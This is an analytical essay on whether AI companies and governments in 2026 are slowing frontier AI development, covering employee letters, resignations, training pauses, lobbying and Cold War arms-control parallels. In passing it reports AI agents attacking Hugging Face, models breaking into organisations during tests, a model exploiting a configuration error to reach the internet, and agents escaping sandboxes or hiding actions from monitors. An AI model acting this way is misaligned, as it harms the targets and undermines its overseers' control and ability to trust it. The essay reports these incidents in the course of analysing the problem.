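### The case for working inside the companies

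People who fear AI but work for its developers can defend their choice by pointing out that they can study the most capable models before anyone else sees them. They don't have to believe that their own company should win. Hubinger made a related point in his interview for *Big Picture AI Safety*, saying that theoretical work had been the best available when models were weak, but that experiments on capable models had become much more useful.

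Insiders can also change what their employers do. Safety researchers have persuaded laboratories to devote significant computing power to alignment, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. People with similar views who went into government helped bring about the 2023 executive order on AI in the United States, testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act, and Britain's AI Security Institute. President Trump later revoked the executive order, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay the AI Act.

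In the best-known reply in *Big Picture AI Safety*, Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. Five of the 17 interviewees thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Employees of AI companies have a financial interest in their company's success, and some have signed agreements that limit what they can say about it, in a few cases for life. Activists worry about "safetywashing", in which a company points to its safety researchers as a reason to trust it while it builds ever more powerful models.

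Whether an insider does good depends on what would happen if that person left. If a less worried replacement would do the same work, leaving removes a critic without slowing the work. But if the person is unusually good at making models more capable, staying adds to the danger. A safety researcher therefore has a better case for staying than someone who trains larger models, as Coxon did. Insiders also have bargaining power that outsiders lack, but Zvi expects them to lose it over time.

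### The employee letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The employees who signed it asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The organisers made the statement easy to sign by referring to pacing rather than a pause and to preparing rather than acting, and by not mentioning extinction. Zvi thought stronger wording would have lost many signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement progress but said it was still "softpedaling", and he wanted it to mention an option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control.

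As a result, people with very different views could sign. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good and wanted it planned properly in case anyone tried it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. So we can't tell from the number of signatures how many employees wanted AI to slow down.

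The signatures are some evidence of a fear of speaking openly. Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267 of 1,134) withheld their names, even though the request was mild and Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed it by the next day. Some may not have known that their employers would approve, and others may only have wanted to avoid harassment online.

The companies may also have attracted different kinds of people. By Andrew Trask's rough count, which took employee numbers from LinkedIn, about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic partly because of concerns about safety, and it has attracted worried researchers since. But it was also easier to sign at a company whose chief executive had signed, and these figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

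Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that the letter mattered because coordination would become possible once people at all the laboratories, in China as well as the United States, could see that the others also wanted to slow down. Game theorists call this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. In a trust dilemma, a public list of signatories can help even if it reveals nothing new about the technology. But the employers most represented on this list were all American, so it showed little about what people at Chinese laboratories wanted.

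On 4 September, a group of state legislators called on the laboratories to work together to "pace the frontier" in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website. Eight days later, Amodei used the same phrase as the title of his essay.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had signed the July letter, as had Hubinger. On 8 September Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers softened their language in the press but expressed fear privately, in effect accusing them of knowledge falsification. Fortune (2026) reported that his post had more than 150 million views within two days.

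Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that he left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, which suggests that he once saw some value in working for a more careful builder. Four months later he no longer thought that was enough. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

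Jacob Coxon gave up equity when he quit Anthropic, which makes his decision more credible than a signature. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He kept shares in OpenAI, so he still had a financial interest in the industry. He also said that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He feared, however, that competition could force it to cut corners. He thought people in the industry were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and used that fear to justify pushing ahead.

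The next day Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about what people at Anthropic believed, but added that current models could not cause extinction. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* reported that Samuel Marks, who also leads safety research there, supported Coxon in a personal capacity. These replies are the clearest link in any cascade among the developers, because both men were responding to Coxon and said more about the danger than the July letter had. They also kept their jobs, so colleagues could see that publicly agreeing with Coxon did not mean dismissal. Amodei later said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

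Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Those people helped spread his message. Some supporters of faster AI development saw a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. The help Coxon received may explain some of the attention, but it doesn't explain why Hubinger agreed with him, unless Hubinger was lying about his beliefs.

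Coxon's departure also removed a critic from Anthropic. Several researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but most had criticised OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). If other worried employees follow Coxon, Anthropic could look more comfortable with the race without having changed anyone's mind. Hubinger and Marks kept their influence by staying, but their presence can also help a company that wants to look responsible.

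### Changed minds or changed speech

People had already believed much of what they said in 2026. Ball admitted that he had toned down his concerns for years to avoid being called a "doomer", a clear case of falsification. The belief that AI might cause extinction had been respectable since 2023, and even conditional support for stopping was common by then. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This was easy to agree with because each expert could decide how much danger was sufficient. An expert who agreed could, like Amodei, reject a slowdown in 2023 and ask for one in 2026 without having hidden anything.

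Other people say they changed their minds because of the technology, and don't claim to have been hiding a doubt. One commenter whom Zvi quoted used to think slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, would have achieved nothing. He had since seen AI agents greatly speed up the best alignment researchers he knew, and he thought six extra months might now be decisive. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and had begun to wish they were harder to find.

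A cascade, in which each person who speaks makes the next less afraid to, would produce much the same sequence of events as separate reactions to new evidence. The July letter, Pachocki's essay, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all followed the attack on Hugging Face within two months. If each person was reacting separately to the attack, the order would be a coincidence, but in a cascade a smaller incident might have had the same effect. Pachocki published before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot have prompted his essay, while Hubinger and Marks were plainly answering Coxon.

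It would take anonymous answers from the same researchers before and after July 2026, including those who had left, to tell whether their beliefs changed or only what they said. The published numbers come from different people answering different questions. Employees who disagreed with the July letter could show it only by not signing, but supporters who were afraid to sign would not have signed either.

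## Whether developers act on the new fear

A developer may slow down because it fears building advanced AI, or for other reasons, such as a lawsuit or a shortage of chips. Four tests help distinguish a real shift from a change in what developers say.

A developer that is really acting on the new fear gives something up, such as revenue, staff time or part of its lead. It commits to restraint that still binds it later, when restraint may have become inconvenient, and outsiders can check that it has done so. It also keeps that commitment when a rival advances, which is when the fear of not building is strongest.

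Checking matters to rivals as well as to the public. In a trust dilemma, developers hold back only if they expect others to, so restraint that rivals can't see gives them no reason to join in. A developer that fails the tests may still be sincere, because in a prisoner's dilemma it may race even though it is afraid. Failing means only that its fear of building is not yet strong enough to change what it does.

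### Two moves back towards racing

Musk signed the open letter of March 2023 calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had incorporated xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he introduced it to the public that July. He said then that he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. In 2025 he told an audience of young founders that his worries had made him slow to work on AI, but that he came to realise it would happen with or without him and preferred taking part to watching.

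Musk did not break the terms of the letter, because xAI's first model, released in November 2023, was weaker than GPT-4. For the same reason, a pause would have hardly slowed him down, but it would have delayed OpenAI while xAI hired researchers and bought chips. He had been warning about AI for years, so this doesn't prove that he signed to catch up. He would have signed whether he was worried about AI or wanted to catch up, so his signature is poor evidence of either motive.

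Anthropic's change of policy is more informative, because the company gave up a promise that might have required a large sacrifice. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. In place of the old pledge, Anthropic promised to publish safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

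Kaplan's reason is serious. In the illustrative model, holding back while a rival races makes sense only if the player's own entry adds enough danger, and Anthropic's case for existing rests on the assumption that its entry adds little. But a pledge to stop matters most when a rival is close, which is when the new policy releases Anthropic from its pledge. The change also shows that a voluntary promise only weakly binds a company that can rewrite it.

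Anthropic's written policy alone does not show how much restraint it exercised. In February, the same month that it weakened its promise of restraint, the company began holding back its model Mythos. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, reports that it held the model back until June, and that its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

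### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced a slowdown on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time.

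Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research, and that many Astra workloads would stay paused until the company had moved them to safer systems. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about 20 per cent. Greg Brockman, now the company's president, later said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to move engineers to security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

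All these figures come from OpenAI. The company would not say when the slowdown had begun or when work would return to its usual pace, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, which drew on reporting by *The Guardian*.

It is also unclear how much of this was fear of building advanced AI. A company whose agents have broken into another company has to repair its security, whatever its leaders think about extinction. OpenAI explained the August slowdown in similar terms, saying in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and that it had slowed down to meet its own standards. That is a fear of building, but a limited one that better security could relieve.

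Altman went further on 14 September. According to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), he wrote that progress should be slower than it could be but should not stop, and that no competitive pressure among American companies could justify recklessness. Within a week OpenAI had to decide whether to act on this, when one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company paused the training of its most capable models.

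OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed these weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

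Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's pause, and OpenAI waited another nine days before resuming. This is some evidence that OpenAI could hold back while a rival advanced, but 11 days is too short to be a serious test. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

The public did not learn that training had resumed until 23 October, when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported it. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had described several new weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A rival deciding whether to hold back as well would have had to take OpenAI's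 word about those repairs.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Shelving a finished model means losing sales, so this passes the test of cost more clearly than the pauses do. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve it, because customers would complain, and perhaps sue, if a product acted without their authorisation. Shelving a release also doesn't prevent a developer from using the model in its own research, where recursive self-improvement would happen.

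### Anthropic's delays and the November essay

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. A month later it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI's pauses, these measures followed an accident. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

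Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay was one of several sacrifices Anthropic made. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run models, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that it had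 found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei set out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Companies would have to accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement. Regulators could also stop the training or release of a model that passed a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety.

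The speed limit would be a waiting period. After it finished training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to make later models more capable, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This would give researchers time to study the new model before the developer used it to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for safety and security work.

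These steps pass the tests only in part. Anthropic gives something up by taking them, but they hardly bind it. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment. He promised to extend the pretraining delay if Anthropic's progress on safety was unsatisfactory in January, but Anthropic itself will judge whether it is satisfactory. Tech Trenches, a commentator's newsletter, objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or would see the day training began. It also pointed out that Amodei does not say that anyone checks whether staff keep to the 14 days.

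The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, supports the claim that the delay is real. In it, Anthropic said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. It listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches accepted that Anthropic had probably rescheduled something.

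Evaluators embedded in AI companies could settle the remaining questions about whether developers act on the new fear. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. About 80 per cent of the increase in speed probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Evaluators who can measure that can also check when a training run starts and which model a research team is using. But Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

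METR's estimate is also awkward for Anthropic. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported it as a comparison with the previous year. So when Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down that autumn, the company was improving its own models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also kept releasing models, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

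Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report hostile to Amodei. Anthropic kept to its delay anyway. Its February policy would have allowed it to go ahead if it had no significant lead, so in this case the company may have done more than it had promised. In January, Anthropic will face a harder choice between starting on time and falling further behind.

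### How much time these steps would gain

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long each measure would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
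| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

They estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length, though they suspected that the true number was slightly higher. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the January run will presumably use better methods than a November run would have. A waiting period, by contrast, keeps the newest AI out of the research that produces the next one, which is where Amodei expects progress to get out of control.

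These numbers are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stressed how uncertain they are. They also rest on generous assumptions. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Amodei proposed it only for models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer who improved a model in small steps might seldom have to wait. The 14-day estimate assumes that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, which Anthropic has not promised. The estimates also depend on how much new models speed up research, since keeping a model out of the laboratory causes little delay if the model would not have helped much.

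If the estimates are roughly right, even the 60–90-day wait falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The rest would have to come from a regulator, which could lengthen the wait or block models with inadequate safeguards. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He wants the United States to pause such research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

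By these estimates, the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would do more to slow the arrival of dangerous AI than the six-week delay. The delay attracted the headlines and may have hurt Anthropic more in competition with Google and OpenAI. So although how much a developer gives up is evidence of what it fears, it is a poor measure of how much safer the world becomes.

### Who gains from slowing down

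In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both trying to establish market dominance before selling shares to the public, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* pointed out. A company in that position might welcome a slowdown that kept its rivals behind it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that rules aimed at frontier laboratories would be written by the companies that can afford many lawyers, which would use them to shut others out. Tech Trenches argued that a company that has just raised $81 billion from selling shares can afford testing, evaluators and waiting periods, but that these would be a greater burden on a laboratory still trying to reach the frontier.

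The timing of Amodei's essay added to the suspicion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the essay appeared 11 days later, and the shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought a slowdown would cost. Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors in October, so most of them already knew about it. MSCI, a company that compiles stock-market indexes, was also adding the shares to its global indexes on the day the essay appeared, which forced index funds to buy them.

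Lobbying is better evidence, because companies pay for it and it affects laws. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores accused technology companies of telling the public one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, Axios reported. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments had not yet required, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. This doesn't answer Bores's accusation, since a company can adopt its own safeguards and still fight a law that would make them compulsory.

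Anthropic has a similar problem. In October *Politico* reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if it showed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on outside evaluation and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy lead soon said that the company would revise the part about state law, and in November Amodei wrote that federal law should be a minimum that states could exceed. The company may have changed its view, or only its public position after people saw the draft.

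OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They also noted that the September pause had been a real competitive setback, and that a company slowing down alone cannot know whether others are doing the same.

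Their remedy does little to solve that problem. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that they named nobody to verify the limits and set no penalty for breaking them. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI made a real concession by promising to publish its figures, since competitors could learn from them. But it calculates the figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, and Pachocki admitted that they are hard to compare between companies.

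### When interest and conviction agree

A person can believe something that is also profitable, and Amodei's need to satisfy investors does not show that he cares about nothing else. Alberto considers him mostly honest and points out that Amodei called for safety regulation long before he had the power to influence it.

Part of Amodei's proposal, a compulsory waiting period, would also hurt the leading companies most, because a developer gains more from using its newest model in research if that model is better than everybody else's. METR found that most of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from its own AI, so a wait would remove some of Anthropic's current advantage. Someone who wanted only to protect a lead would be unlikely to start with a waiting period, though they might like the testing costs and the limits on Chinese access to chips.

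But Amodei's strategy makes his motives difficult to separate. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts responsible practices and other companies copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works better when Anthropic leads, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. If he is right, almost anything that makes Anthropic richer or more advanced can also count as a contribution to safety. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

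We can tell whether a developer is acting from fear or for profit only when the two motives would lead it to act differently. That will happen if Anthropic's safeguards are still inadequate in January and a rival has moved ahead. A company acting from fear would extend its delay and let evaluators publish the reasons, while one acting for profit would decide that its safeguards were good enough at about the time its competitors released something better. Competition has distorted safety judgements before. As Homeland Security Newswire recalled, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result.

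Legislation provides another, quicker test. If Anthropic wants the law Amodei described, its lobbyists should support a bill that lets officials halt the company's models and states go further, even when a milder bill is available. OpenAI could answer Bores's criticism by supporting a compulsory audit law in a state where it has opposed one. Public lobbying records and the text of proposed amendments would show whether either company had done so.

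OpenAI's promise never to give up human control in order to build superintelligence is harder to test, because the company would have to decline to train a model that it had the chips, the money and a commercial reason to train. Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should lie, so OpenAI could train almost any model and still claim to have kept the promise.

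## How governments weigh the two fears

A company can slow its own work, but only governments can restrain its domestic rivals and negotiate with foreign ones. Any slowdown of more than a few months therefore depends on governments coming to fear advanced AI more than they fear lacking it. The American government had not reached that point by the end of November 2026. But states have turned against dangerous technologies before, and political scientists who study nuclear weapons have tried to explain why.

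### How a state changes its mind

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union remained enemies but came to follow some common rules about nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (1987) attributed this partly to what leaders on both sides had learned. In simple learning, a government finds a better way to reach the same goal, as when it discovers that its missiles are vulnerable and builds more of them. In complex learning, it sees that its goals conflict and changes its priorities, as when it concludes that its own build-up is making it less safe. Complex learning is the kind that can turn a fear of not building into a fear of building.

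People in the same government do not all learn the same thing. Nye quotes two Soviet officers from 1965. General Talenskii thought no illusion was more dangerous than the idea that nuclear war could still serve political ends, while Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory in advance led to "moral disarmament".

In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) builds on Nye's work by separating what leaders learn about the effects of nuclear weapons from what they conclude about policy. Two people who agree about blast and fallout can still disagree about whether to abolish the weapons, keep them in a stable balance or seek superiority. Knopf therefore thinks peace between nuclear powers is more likely if their leaders draw similar conclusions from the facts.

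To show that learning mattered, we need evidence that leaders' beliefs changed before their policy did. Otherwise we can easily argue in a circle, inferring from a treaty that leaders learned something and then using that learning to explain the treaty.

Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to rely on theories about what would happen. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the theories behind arms control to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect. This community was made up of several factions that shared some ideas and many opponents, much like the AI safety community. Politicians selected some of the experts' ideas, which then took hold in government and spread to other countries. If Adler is right, a good argument can go unused for years until a politician has a reason to adopt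 it.

### Missile defence

In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. The Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles, and Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade Kosygin that both countries should give up such defences. Kosygin was indignant and, as McNamara later told the story, replied that defence was moral and attack immoral.

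To illustrate McNamara's argument with invented numbers, suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and thinks 400 must be able to reach the enemy to deter an attack. If the enemy's defences can stop 70 per cent, only 300 get through, so the country needs about 333 more to deliver 400. If the enemy strikes first and destroys 800 of the country's original 1,000 warheads, the defences can stop 70 per cent of the remaining 200, and only 60 arrive. Defences that could not stop a full attack might stop most of a weakened reply, which is why they can look like preparation for a first strike.

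Three months after Glassboro, McNamara announced that the United States would build its own missile defence. In the same speech he warned that each side's build-up provoked the other's. He justified the system mainly as protection against China, which had tested its first hydrogen bomb six days before the Glassboro meeting. Johnson was also under pressure from Congress and his military chiefs, who wanted a defence against the Soviet Union. McNamara's complex learning had not spread to the rest of the government, and China gave them a reason to build the kind of system he had advised Kosygin at Glassboro to give up.

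In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. Soviet leaders had accepted McNamara's conclusion within five years, and Adler's theory suggests it may have reached them through scientists. American scientists had been making the case against missile defence to Soviet colleagues since at least 1964 at the Pugwash conferences, international meetings of scientists that Joseph Rotblat helped found.

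But Soviet interest in limiting missile defences also grew after the United States decided to build a system. Soviet leaders may simply have feared that American technology would beat theirs, without becoming any more convinced that defences were dangerous. President Richard Nixon used the American system as a bargaining chip for this reason. In August 1969, after protests by people who did not want nuclear-armed interceptors near their cities, the system survived in the Senate only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Knopf found that protest movements in this period could put arms control on the agenda but had little influence on the details once negotiations began.

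Learning and bargaining may both have been necessary, and one treaty is not enough to separate their effects. The treaty also did less than its supporters hoped. Both countries kept adding warheads, President Ronald Reagan revived missile defence in 1983, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. A state's beliefs are those of its officials, so their successors can abandon them.

### Biological weapons

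The history of biological weapons fits less well with the idea that rivals learn together. On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons and confine its research to defence, without asking for anything in return. Officials had concluded that germs were slow and unpredictable weapons, of little use to a country that had nuclear ones. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued that by developing such weapons the United States was showing poorer countries how to get a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

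In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention that banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people nearby. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote after he left for the United States that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were only hiding their own programme.

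Soviet leaders knew the same facts about germs as the Americans and drew the opposite conclusion. An official who doubts that China would follow an American pause in AI can fairly cite this case, since American restraint did not persuade the Soviet Union to do the same, even after it had signed a treaty. Yet the United States lost very little by its restraint (v was high in the illustrative model), because even a large Soviet lead in biological weapons left the American nuclear deterrent intact.

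Whether the same would be true of AI depends on how much of an advantage a lead in AI would give a country. Someone who expects superintelligence to make nuclear deterrence useless cannot reason as Nixon did. But someone who agrees with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that the first country to build AGI might not dominate the others could accept some cheating by a rival. The commercial incentives also differ, because Nixon gave up weapons that nobody could sell, while AI companies expect to earn trillions.

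### Washington's position in 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American position in September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. He was predicting what China would do, though he stated it as fact. In a trust dilemma, an official who announces that the rival will race makes a race more likely.

Trump has rejected restraint more broadly. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed to be managed carefully. He had repeatedly warned that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News'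 *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). Trump therefore admits that AI carries some danger but treats losing the race as worse.

The White House accord of 29 September reflects the same ranking. Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The companies agreed to guard against risks from their own models but not to build more slowly, so a government can support the accord and still be just as afraid of losing.

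Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen weaken the case that America has no time to spare. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported his view that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own advanced chips. The best Nvidia chip China could buy, under licence, was the second-tier H200. The Commerce Department had also just restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power.

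Bessent's two claims are compatible, because a country can be years behind in chips but only months behind in AI models if its developers use chips more efficiently or train on a leader's outputs. But if he is right about the chips, China would find it hard to build much more powerful models quickly, and the United States could probably delay somewhat without losing its lead. He would need to estimate how long it could delay before anyone could conclude that even a short delay is too risky.

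In the same interview, Bessent said that keeping American labs ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Kosygin justified Moscow's missile system in much the same way. Bessent may be sincere, but a Chinese official who saw a wider American lead in hacking as preparation for an attack would be reasoning as McNamara did.

### The talks with Beijing

At their September meeting in Washington, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The announcement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). This sequence is consistent with Knopf's finding that public pressure can set an agenda, but the timing alone does not show that public pressure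 set this one.

The two governments published different versions of the agreement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for all AI. It also said the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while Beijing said it would take place in November.

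On 10 November Bessent said he hoped the dialogue would lead the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, and warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. Sharing test methods would be a real step towards the exchange of safety work that Rendall and colleagues recommend.

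The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

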